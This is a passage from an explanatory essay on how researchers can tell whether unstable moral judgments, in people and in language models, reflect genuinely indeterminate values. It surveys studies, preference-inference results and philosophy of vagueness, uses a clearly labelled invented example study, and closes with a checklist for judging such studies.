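But these cases show that OpenAI's specification leaves a request open, not that people's values do. OpenAI could add a sentence that settles the request, and models trained on the new version might then agree, but this wouldn't show that people's values favour the new rule. A specification can also fail to cover a case about which nearly everyone has the same firm view. To find out whether values settle these requests, researchers have to ask people about them.

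### Agreement from shared training data

Agreement among twelve models is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve people who thought about a case separately, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text and may share mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, averaging n models is only as precise as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging twelve models is about as precise as averaging 1.8 independent ones.

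Madur points out that textbooks and blogs discuss the classic trolley cases, and that all five models almost certainly saw such material in training. Their agreement on the 79 easy scenarios may partly come from repeating familiar answers. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed especially strongly with each other in ambiguous scenarios. Neither result shows how much of the agreement comes from shared errors, because nobody knows whether those cases have right answers or what they would be.

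Easy novel cases can show whether two models share errors, because the correct answer is clear but is unlikely to appear in the training data. One such case, from the earlier set of eight, is a choice between the only copy of a woman's mind and a computer full of old invoices. Suppose each model answers 10% of such cases wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of cases. If both are wrong on 6%, they share most of their errors, and their agreement on hard cases deserves little weight.

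### Consistency without better judgment

Training can also make a single model more consistent without improving its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, on dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred.

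Reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios before training and in 6.6% after. Someone who measured only these flips might conclude that training had resolved cases that were previously open for the model.

Other tests showed no such improvement. The model sided with whichever party narrated a quarrel 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before. It accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The experiment used one small model, trained only once in each version, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but two variants of the training had similar results.

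Consistency was even easier to produce without training. When the researchers added four worked examples to the original model's prompt, order changed only 2.1% of its verdicts. Even randomly chosen examples lowered the figure to 4.3%. The first set of examples also led the model to call 32 of 587 easy scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. The four examples more likely taught the model a fixed way of responding than settled hundreds of moral conflicts. That would make its answers stable in the way a traffic convention makes drivers' behavior stable.

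### The same case in another language

The language of a question can also change a model's verdict. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin et al., 2025) tested 13 models in six languages. For one dataset, native speakers of each language had supplied the moral judgments, so translation can't explain the differences in scores between languages. The models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is a perfect match with the majority of native speakers, was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

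If the models had adopted each community's values along with its language, these scores should have been closer together. Hindi speakers may have disagreed more among themselves, which would lower any model's score, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The verdicts differed more across languages than the stated moral outlook did. Farid and colleagues found that the most accurate model's reasoning appealed mainly to consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed mainly to duties.

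Missing information may explain some of the differences between a model's judgments in different languages. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, had six models rate how acceptable actions were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages. Some stories involved matters such as taxes or bribes but left it unclear whether the country's institutions worked. Others stated whether they did, and control stories concerned private matters such as deceiving a friend. Ratings differed more between languages on the unclear stories than on the controls (p = 0.007). A model may rate actions as if officials were less reliable when it is prompted in Bengali than when it is prompted in Danish.

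The evidence for this is tentative. Powdthavee's main planned comparison, between unclear and explicit stories, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences between languages also weren't significantly associated with the quality of the countries' institutions in the full sample. Even on the unclear story with the most variation, the standard deviation between languages was only about a third of a point. Still, a researcher should state the relevant facts in every language before treating a difference in verdicts as a difference in values.

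### Do models waver where people disagree?

If models were uncertain about the same moral cases that divide people, developers could use that uncertainty to find cases for people to review. The MoralChoice results are mildly encouraging, since most models were less certain about the ambiguous scenarios. But this result compares two groups of scenarios, so it is little evidence of whether a model is more uncertain about the particular scenarios that divide people most.

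In the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely chose to flip a coin. The researchers warn that this can hide morally relevant uncertainty and make a model seem more confident than the people whose decisions it might replace. However, the rate of coin flips may be a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave two models 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had also rated, and had them judge which argument in each pair was better. The models declared a tie in only 0.4% and 3.6% of pairs, but reversed their choice far more often when the order of the arguments changed.

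Those reversals were more common when people gave the two arguments similar ratings. The larger model reversed itself on 16.6% of pairs with close ratings and 2.6% of pairs with ratings far apart. For the smaller model, the figures were 35.1% and 22.7%. These judgments were about the quality of arguments, not about what anyone should do. Close ratings could mean either that people thought the arguments equally good or that they firmly disagreed.

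Experiments with images are less encouraging. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image-recognition models with the labels that people had given the same pictures. On 50.4% of pictures of animals and vehicles and 33.5% of pictures of facial expressions, all eight models agreed but people disagreed. The first figure is high partly because 51 people labelled each picture and a single dissenter counted as disagreement. If each person and each model had a 1% chance of a slip, the 51 people would disagree on about 40% of pictures and the eight models on about 8%. The correlations between a model's uncertainty and the spread of people's labels are more informative. They ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, which is too weak for developers to rely on.

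The same test would be difficult to run on moral cases from the Moral Machine, which collected only about 1.5 decisions per possible dilemma. That is too few to estimate reliably how people split on any one dilemma. Researchers would have to group similar dilemmas or give a few hundred fixed ones to new participants.

Asking those participants twice would be better still. A model that gives each of two patients a probability of 50% could be matching either an even split between people with firm views or each person's own uncertainty. To tell which, researchers need some cases where people disagree but rarely change their answers, like the most evenly split kidney pair, and others where the same people often change their answers.

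Until such tests exist, disagreement between models is most useful for choosing which cases to give to people. Suppose several models judge 1,000 new cases and disagree on 200 of them by more than their noise floors. The researcher should retest people on those 200 and on a random sample of the other 800, because shared training data may have produced false agreement. If people often reverse themselves on 30 of the 200 disputed cases and on 5 of 100 sampled from the rest, about 40 of the 800 undisputed cases are unstable. Retesting only the disputed cases would have missed those 40, which are more than half of all the unstable cases.

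## What unstable judgments can and cannot establish

No single test separates indeterminate values from every other cause of unstable answers. For example, if a small improvement to one option doesn't change someone's answers, that is evidence against a near-tie, but she may still lack a fact she needs. Researchers have to combine tests and look for the explanation that fits all the results.

| Explanation | Retest | Sweetening | Opt-out | Rewording | Reflection |
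|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Stray answers among consistent ones | Little change | Rare | No effect beyond the noise floor | Fewer reversals |
| Near-tie | Frequent reversals | More choices of the improved option | At one step of a series, if any | Small nudges can flip answers | May reveal the small difference |
| Missing information | Reversals until the person has the fact | Depends on what she assumes | She asks for the fact | Answers change if the wording suggests different facts | No help without the fact |
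| Real change | One switch, which lasts | Little change | Rare | No effect beyond the noise floor | She rejects her old answer |
| Stable disagreement | Each person repeats their own answer | Few people switch | Rare | No effect beyond the noise floor | People stay apart |
| Indeterminacy | Often frequent reversals | No change, or the same rise as in a near-tie | At several steps | Answers may follow the wording | No lasting answer, or an arbitrary one |

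The table shows typical results, and more than one explanation can be true of the same group. It leaves out hidden answers, which would produce much the same results as indeterminacy unless reflection uncovers them.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose 200 people judge the hardest case about copied minds. A fire crew can rescue one copied mind that has lived separately for 20 years, or two that were a single mind until an hour ago. Everyone answers twice in one session and twice more a week later, always in the same wording. (All the results here are invented.)

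Two answers from the same person differ 26% of the time, both within and between sessions. The rate is 4% for the easy choice between a woman's only copy and a computer full of invoices, so people seem to understand the unfamiliar material. They also show little sign of having changed their minds during the week, since the rate is no higher between sessions than within them.

If everyone erred at the same rate, about 20 people would split their four answers evenly. In the study, 32 did, which is more than two standard deviations higher, so some people probably choose each option about half the time. Another 108 people gave the same answer all four times, 60 for the two recent copies and 48 for the single mind, so much of the group's division comes from firm disagreement.

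The researcher follows up with the 32 people who split evenly. Seven ask whether the two recent copies will live separate lives. Once they learn that the copies will, six consistently choose to rescue them, which leaves 26 of the 32.

Next, the researcher improves one option, so that rescuing the single mind also spares it a month of pain. The 26 prefer this to the original version 98% of the time, but they choose it over the two recent copies in only 56 of 104 answers (54%). If they had valued the original options almost equally, they would have chosen the improved one about 70% of the time, even with errors four times as large in this harder comparison. A few of the 26 may still have valued them almost equally, but most of them probably didn't.

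The researcher then varies the number of recent copies from one to ten. Eighteen people decline to choose at three or more steps, whether the alternative is a coin flip or a delay, but choose firmly when one option is slightly but clearly better. The other eight flip the coin even when one option is clearly better, perhaps because they think a lottery is fair.

Finally, the 18 read two versions of the case. One calls the recent copies "two people" and the other calls them "one person and a spare". They spend an hour discussing arguments for each rescue. A month later, six have settled on an answer that they give under both wordings. The other 12 still change their answer when the wording changes and say that no further fact would help.

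Someone who answers at random has a 3 in 8 chance of splitting four answers evenly, so the follow-up missed most such people. If all 12 answer at random, then about 32 people in the sample probably do (12 ÷ 0.375), or 16%.

Slips almost certainly don't explain why the 12 people wavered, and near-ties and missing facts are unlikely to. It is fairly likely that these people had no answer they could reach with the help they received. The study can't show whether their values leave the case open or contain an answer they can't find. It gives no reason to call the case indeterminate for the 108 people who never wavered. It also doesn't show that the case is indeterminate for the group, because that depends on how the group combines its members' values.

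### Why neither inference is safe

Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, gives an example of uncertainty without indeterminacy. He doesn't know how much cash is in his wallet, but he is confident that the matter isn't vague. If he guessed twice, he might well name two different sums. In a 1902 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, Charles Sanders Peirce similarly called a proposition vague when the uncertainty comes from indeterminate habits of language rather than from the interpreter's ignorance.

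Inferring carelessness from instability is just as risky. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a fully rational person can look only partly rational if she has to state a preference between options she can't compare. A program that scored annotators on self-agreement would rank the 12 people in the fictional study among the worst, even if they had read carefully.

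Stable answers can also mislead. A nurse who always treats whoever arrived first when two patients have equal need will give the same answer every time, even if she doesn't think the first patient's claim is better. An arbitrary starting number can similarly fix people's answers, and a few worked examples in a prompt can fix a language model's. In the kidney experiments, Dickerson and colleagues found that language models often settled on one choice where people's answers varied. That consistency doesn't show that the models had found a reason people had missed.

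To test whether habit fixed the nurse's answer, a researcher could tell her that the rule came from the sorting order of an old computer system. If she would then happily adopt the opposite rule, her values probably didn't require the first one. She may have a good reason she has never had to state, such as giving patients an incentive to come early, so the researcher should ask for one.

Asking a language model whether a question has an answer is not a reliable way to find out. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested models on problems about combining preferences, including some where the preferences were incomplete or no solution existed. The models systematically failed to distinguish these from problems with a determined answer, even when they only had to verify an answer.

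### The objection that an answer is always there

On the epistemic view, every comparison has an answer, even if nobody can know it. Someone who holds this view can accept every result about the 12 people and still deny that any comparison is indeterminate. *Précis of "Vagueness"* (Williamson, 1997) summarizes the version of the view that Williamson defended in a 1994 book. One advantage of the view is that it leaves classical logic intact.

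In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1995) says that supporters of the epistemic conception have to make it credible that sharp cut-offs exist and explain why we can't locate them. Williamson's explanation is that the exact height at which someone counts as tall depends on how people use the word, and slightly different usage would have moved it. As Gamester describes the argument, any belief about the cut-off could easily have been false, so even a correct belief isn't knowledge.

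The epistemic view is harder to accept for moral words. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty reports the objection that a person facing a moral dilemma could then resolve it by asking a linguistic anthropologist how her community uses "wrong". He also describes an embryo that develops continuously in an incubator. On this view, ending its life to save a cat is permissible at one stage and impermissible at the next, though the two stages are barely distinguishable. A microscopic difference seems too small to matter so much. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the view and argues that various recent objections to it fail.

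Researchers can learn from these tests without settling this debate. If a person could find a hidden answer with more facts or an hour's thought, the tests might reveal it. The hidden-answer explanation predicts exactly the same results as indeterminacy only if no feasible inquiry could find the answer. In that case, no result changes the odds between the two explanations, however many people researchers test.

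Collecting more labels won't help on either view, but what to do can still depend on which view is right. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams distinguishes cases where we don't know what we ought to do from cases where what we ought to do is indeterminate. If one rescue is right but a fire crew can't tell which, choosing the other is a mistake, and it makes sense to weigh how likely that mistake is and how bad it would be. If it is indeterminate which rescue is right, there may be no such mistake to guard against, and the crew needs another way to decide.

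### The objection that reflection would settle it

On a common view, a person's real values are those she would have with full information and ideal reflection. An hour's discussion falls far short of that, so the 12 might still reach a firm answer. This is an objection to the evidence rather than to the definition of value indeterminacy, which already refers to values taken in full.

The researcher can partly test whether more reflection would remove the remaining instability by giving people more time. Six of the 18 people settled on a judgment in the first hour. If another four settle in a second hour and three more in a third, the remaining instability may well disappear. If nobody else settles in either hour, there is less reason to expect that, although an argument no one has thought of might still change their minds.

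Ideal reflection may also lead to more than one conclusion. Suppose 200 new participants all read the same ten arguments about copied minds. Half begin with arguments for counting streams of experience, and the other half with arguments for counting distinct memories. After reading all ten, 70% of the first group and 45% of the second choose to rescue the two recent copies. If that gap persists for months, then what people would choose after considering all the arguments depends on the order in which they read them. Unless there is a reason to prefer one order, each leads to an admissible ranking, and people's reflective values don't settle the case either.

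Letting each person choose her own ideal procedure doesn't solve the problem. She may be torn between procedures, and it would be circular to use the one she would choose after ideal reflection. Some forms of persuasion are easier to exclude. If a skilled speaker could talk the same people into either answer in an hour, their agreement with him is poor evidence of what they valued.

The objection applies equally to stable answers, because some of the 108 people who never wavered may not have heard an argument that would unsettle them.

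### The objection that behaviour can't reveal values

The tests treat some answers as errors and others as signs of what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't justify this division. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do.

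Their model of a person has two parts. A reward function R represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all her skill, carelessness and bias, turns R into her behaviour π, so p(R) = π.

Suppose the program already knows π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. It still has to work out p and R. Any reward function, however strange, predicts her behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, and further observation can't help because there is nothing left to observe. Whatever policy the program follows, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) is at least half the worst possible under at least one reward function.

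Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out such contrived explanations here, though scientists usually reject them because simpler ones are available. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both, and they construct three very simple pairs from π.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
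| Nothing, since every action scores 0 | By a fixed routine that produces π |
| To do what she does (1 for that action, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the highest score |
| To avoid what she does (−1 for that action, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the lowest score |

In any reasonable programming language, specifying each pair takes only a few more instructions than specifying π, so each is close to the simplest explanation possible. A realistic account also has to specify the size of every bias, including how much more arbitrary numbers seem to affect bids for chocolate than bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex than the pairs, but they present that claim as a conjecture.

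Even a realistic account has an equally simple opposite. Change the sign of every number in R, and use a planner −p that changes the signs back before it does anything else. The two changes cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A volunteer who wants to help patients but sometimes makes mistakes behaves exactly like one who wants to harm them and nearly always fails. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) finds that an extra assumption about the structure of a person's planning can rule out some false explanations of their behavior, but not the explanation that they have the opposite goal and nearly always fail.

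The argument also applies to indeterminacy. If a volunteer chooses patient A half the time, the two options may be exactly tied for her, or her values may not settle the choice. But she may also strongly prefer A and judge very unreliably.

In physics, this kind of ambiguity needn't matter. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, a scientist can use either one. But a program that acts for the volunteer has to predict her choices and also identify which of them are mistakes, so that it doesn't copy them.

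### Which assumptions the tests supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that programs need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The tests for indeterminacy also depend on such assumptions.

| Test | Assumption |
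|---|---|
| Easy controls | Nearly everyone wants the obvious answer, and their errors on hard cases are similar |
| Retest | People choose what they favour more often than not, and their errors are independent |
| Sweetening | The improvement is good by the person's own standards, and it would change her answer in a near-tie |
| Opt-out | People decline to choose for the reasons they give |
| Rewording | Both versions state the same facts, and the difference in wording is no reason to answer differently |
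| Reflection | More time and information bring answers closer to a person's values |

Easy controls do the most to exclude the volunteer who wants to harm patients. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes related methods, which learn how wants lead to behaviour from tasks where the reward is already known. When nearly everyone rescues the woman's only copy instead of the invoices, the researcher assumes they wanted to and treats the few other answers as errors. We reject the alternative, that everyone wanted the invoices and chose badly, only because of what we already think about people.

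But people don't share all their assumptions about rationality. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A study should therefore report how its conclusions change under different assumptions. In the fictional study, for example, the result would no longer count against near-ties if errors were 20 times as large in the hard comparison as in the easy one, because near-ties would then give a share of about 54%, which is what the researcher found.

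Evidence about how people reach their choices can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. If she estimated her chances of winning from her cards and called because they were above 50%, she seems to want the money. If she estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called because they were below 50%, she seems to want him to win.

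Even an observer who could look inside Alice's brain would have to know which part of it represented her chance of winning. Attempts to infer values from people's explanations or a language model's written reasoning face the same problem.

### What the data mean on different views of value

Suppose that a year later all 12 people from the fictional study firmly choose to rescue the two recent copies. Philosophers who agree about these data can still disagree about whether the 12 have discovered anything.

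Moral realists hold that moral judgments are attempts to describe moral facts, and that some succeed. The 12 may have found the right answer or moved away from it. A study of their values doesn't show which rescue is better, and even 200 firm and unanimous judgments could be wrong. But realists can accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. Schoenfield argues in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* that if a robust form of realism is true, moral vagueness is in the world itself and not in our language or ignorance. In that case, people who declined to choose might have judged the case correctly.

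Some realists also use vagueness to explain why moral disagreement persists, but Dougherty raises a difficulty. People who can't decide whether a one-year-old cat is a kitten soon agree that it is a borderline case, so well-informed people should be able to agree that a moral question is borderline too. The researcher could ask the 108 people who gave firm answers to discuss whether the case is borderline. If they still insist afterwards that the other side is mistaken, they don't regard the case as borderline, although it might be.

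Constructivists hold that moral facts depend on what people would accept through a suitable procedure, such as reflection under fair conditions. If that procedure left the 12 undecided, there was no further fact for them to miss. If it later led them to agree, their agreement helps make the answer correct. A constructivist should therefore worry most about the experiment in which the order of the arguments changed people's conclusions.

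Expressivists hold that moral judgments express practical attitudes such as plans or disapproval. They have difficulty explaining indeterminacy because they don't start with moral facts that could be indeterminate. Gamester proposes that a moral question is indeterminate if inquiry can't resolve it. The amount of cash in his wallet isn't indeterminate, since he could count it. On this proposal, the researcher should ask people both how unsure they are and whether they think further inquiry would settle the case.

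In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane develops an expressivist account on which vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. If moral comparisons work this way, the 12 hadn't made up their minds when the study ended but did later. They needn't have been mistaken before or have discovered anything since.

### When an optimizer selects the cases

Even an accurate estimate of how many cases are indeterminate can mislead the developers of an AI system, because the system doesn't select outcomes at random. Suppose it can choose among 100,000 outcomes and scores them with a proxy. The numbers below are assumptions.

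| | Indeterminate | Determinate |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Share in the proxy's top band | 1% | 0.01% |
| Number in the top band | 20 | 9.8 |

About 2% of outcomes are indeterminate, but they make up about 67% of the top band (20 of 29.8), which contains the outcomes the system is most likely to choose. A random sample of 500 outcomes would contain about ten indeterminate ones and give a roughly correct overall rate, but there is an 86% chance that it would include no outcomes from the top band.

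The result depends on how much more often indeterminate outcomes reach the top band than determinate ones. In this example, they are 100 times as likely to do so. They would make up 17% of the top band if they were only 10 times as likely, and 2% if they were equally likely. A high ratio is plausible when a proxy learns from familiar cases, because little in its training limits the scores it gives to unfamiliar ones. Developers might lower the ratio by penalizing outcomes that are unlike the training data.

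Developers should therefore test the outcomes their system favours. Here they could test all 30 or so in the top band. If they then change the proxy to exclude the indeterminate ones, other outcomes will take their place, and the developers will have to test again.

An imperfect test makes random samples even less useful. Suppose a test detects 80% of indeterminate outcomes and wrongly flags 5% of determinate ones. Among all 100,000 outcomes, it would flag 1,600 correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so about a quarter of the flags would be right. In the top band, it would flag 16 correctly and, on average, fewer than one wrongly.

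A single-score proxy also hides conflicts between values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* says that when a person has several utilities, an AI assistant's payoff should also have several components. Developers could then check whether an outcome ranks first under every permitted weighting or only under some.

### A checklist for judging a study

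These questions apply to any study that claims to have measured value indeterminacy.

- Does the claim concern individuals or a group? If it concerns a group, how do the researchers combine its members' values?
- Did the same people answer the same question more than once, and at least four times if the study claims to tell occasional errors from guessing?
- Did the researchers measure a noise floor with identical wording, and did participants answer easy novel cases consistently?
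- How did the researchers choose the cases? If they picked those on which people had already disagreed, the results don't show how common indeterminacy is.
- Whom did they exclude, and do they give figures with and without those people? Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency in preference data is biased in a particular direction, so removing inconsistent people can shift the result.
- Did the researchers try improvements of several sizes, and check that participants noticed and valued each one?
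- Could participants decline to choose, ask for a fact, or say that one option was better but they couldn't tell which?
- Did participants see the different wordings together, have time to think, and answer again later?
- Did the researchers look for habits, starting numbers or training that could have made answers stable?
- Which assumptions about error does the conclusion need, and would it survive other reasonable ones?
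- Does the study say how much information and reflection participants had? Its data can support a claim that they found no answer under those conditions, but the claim that no answer exists also needs a philosophical argument.
- If developers will use the result to assess an AI system, do the cases include outcomes that the system would select?
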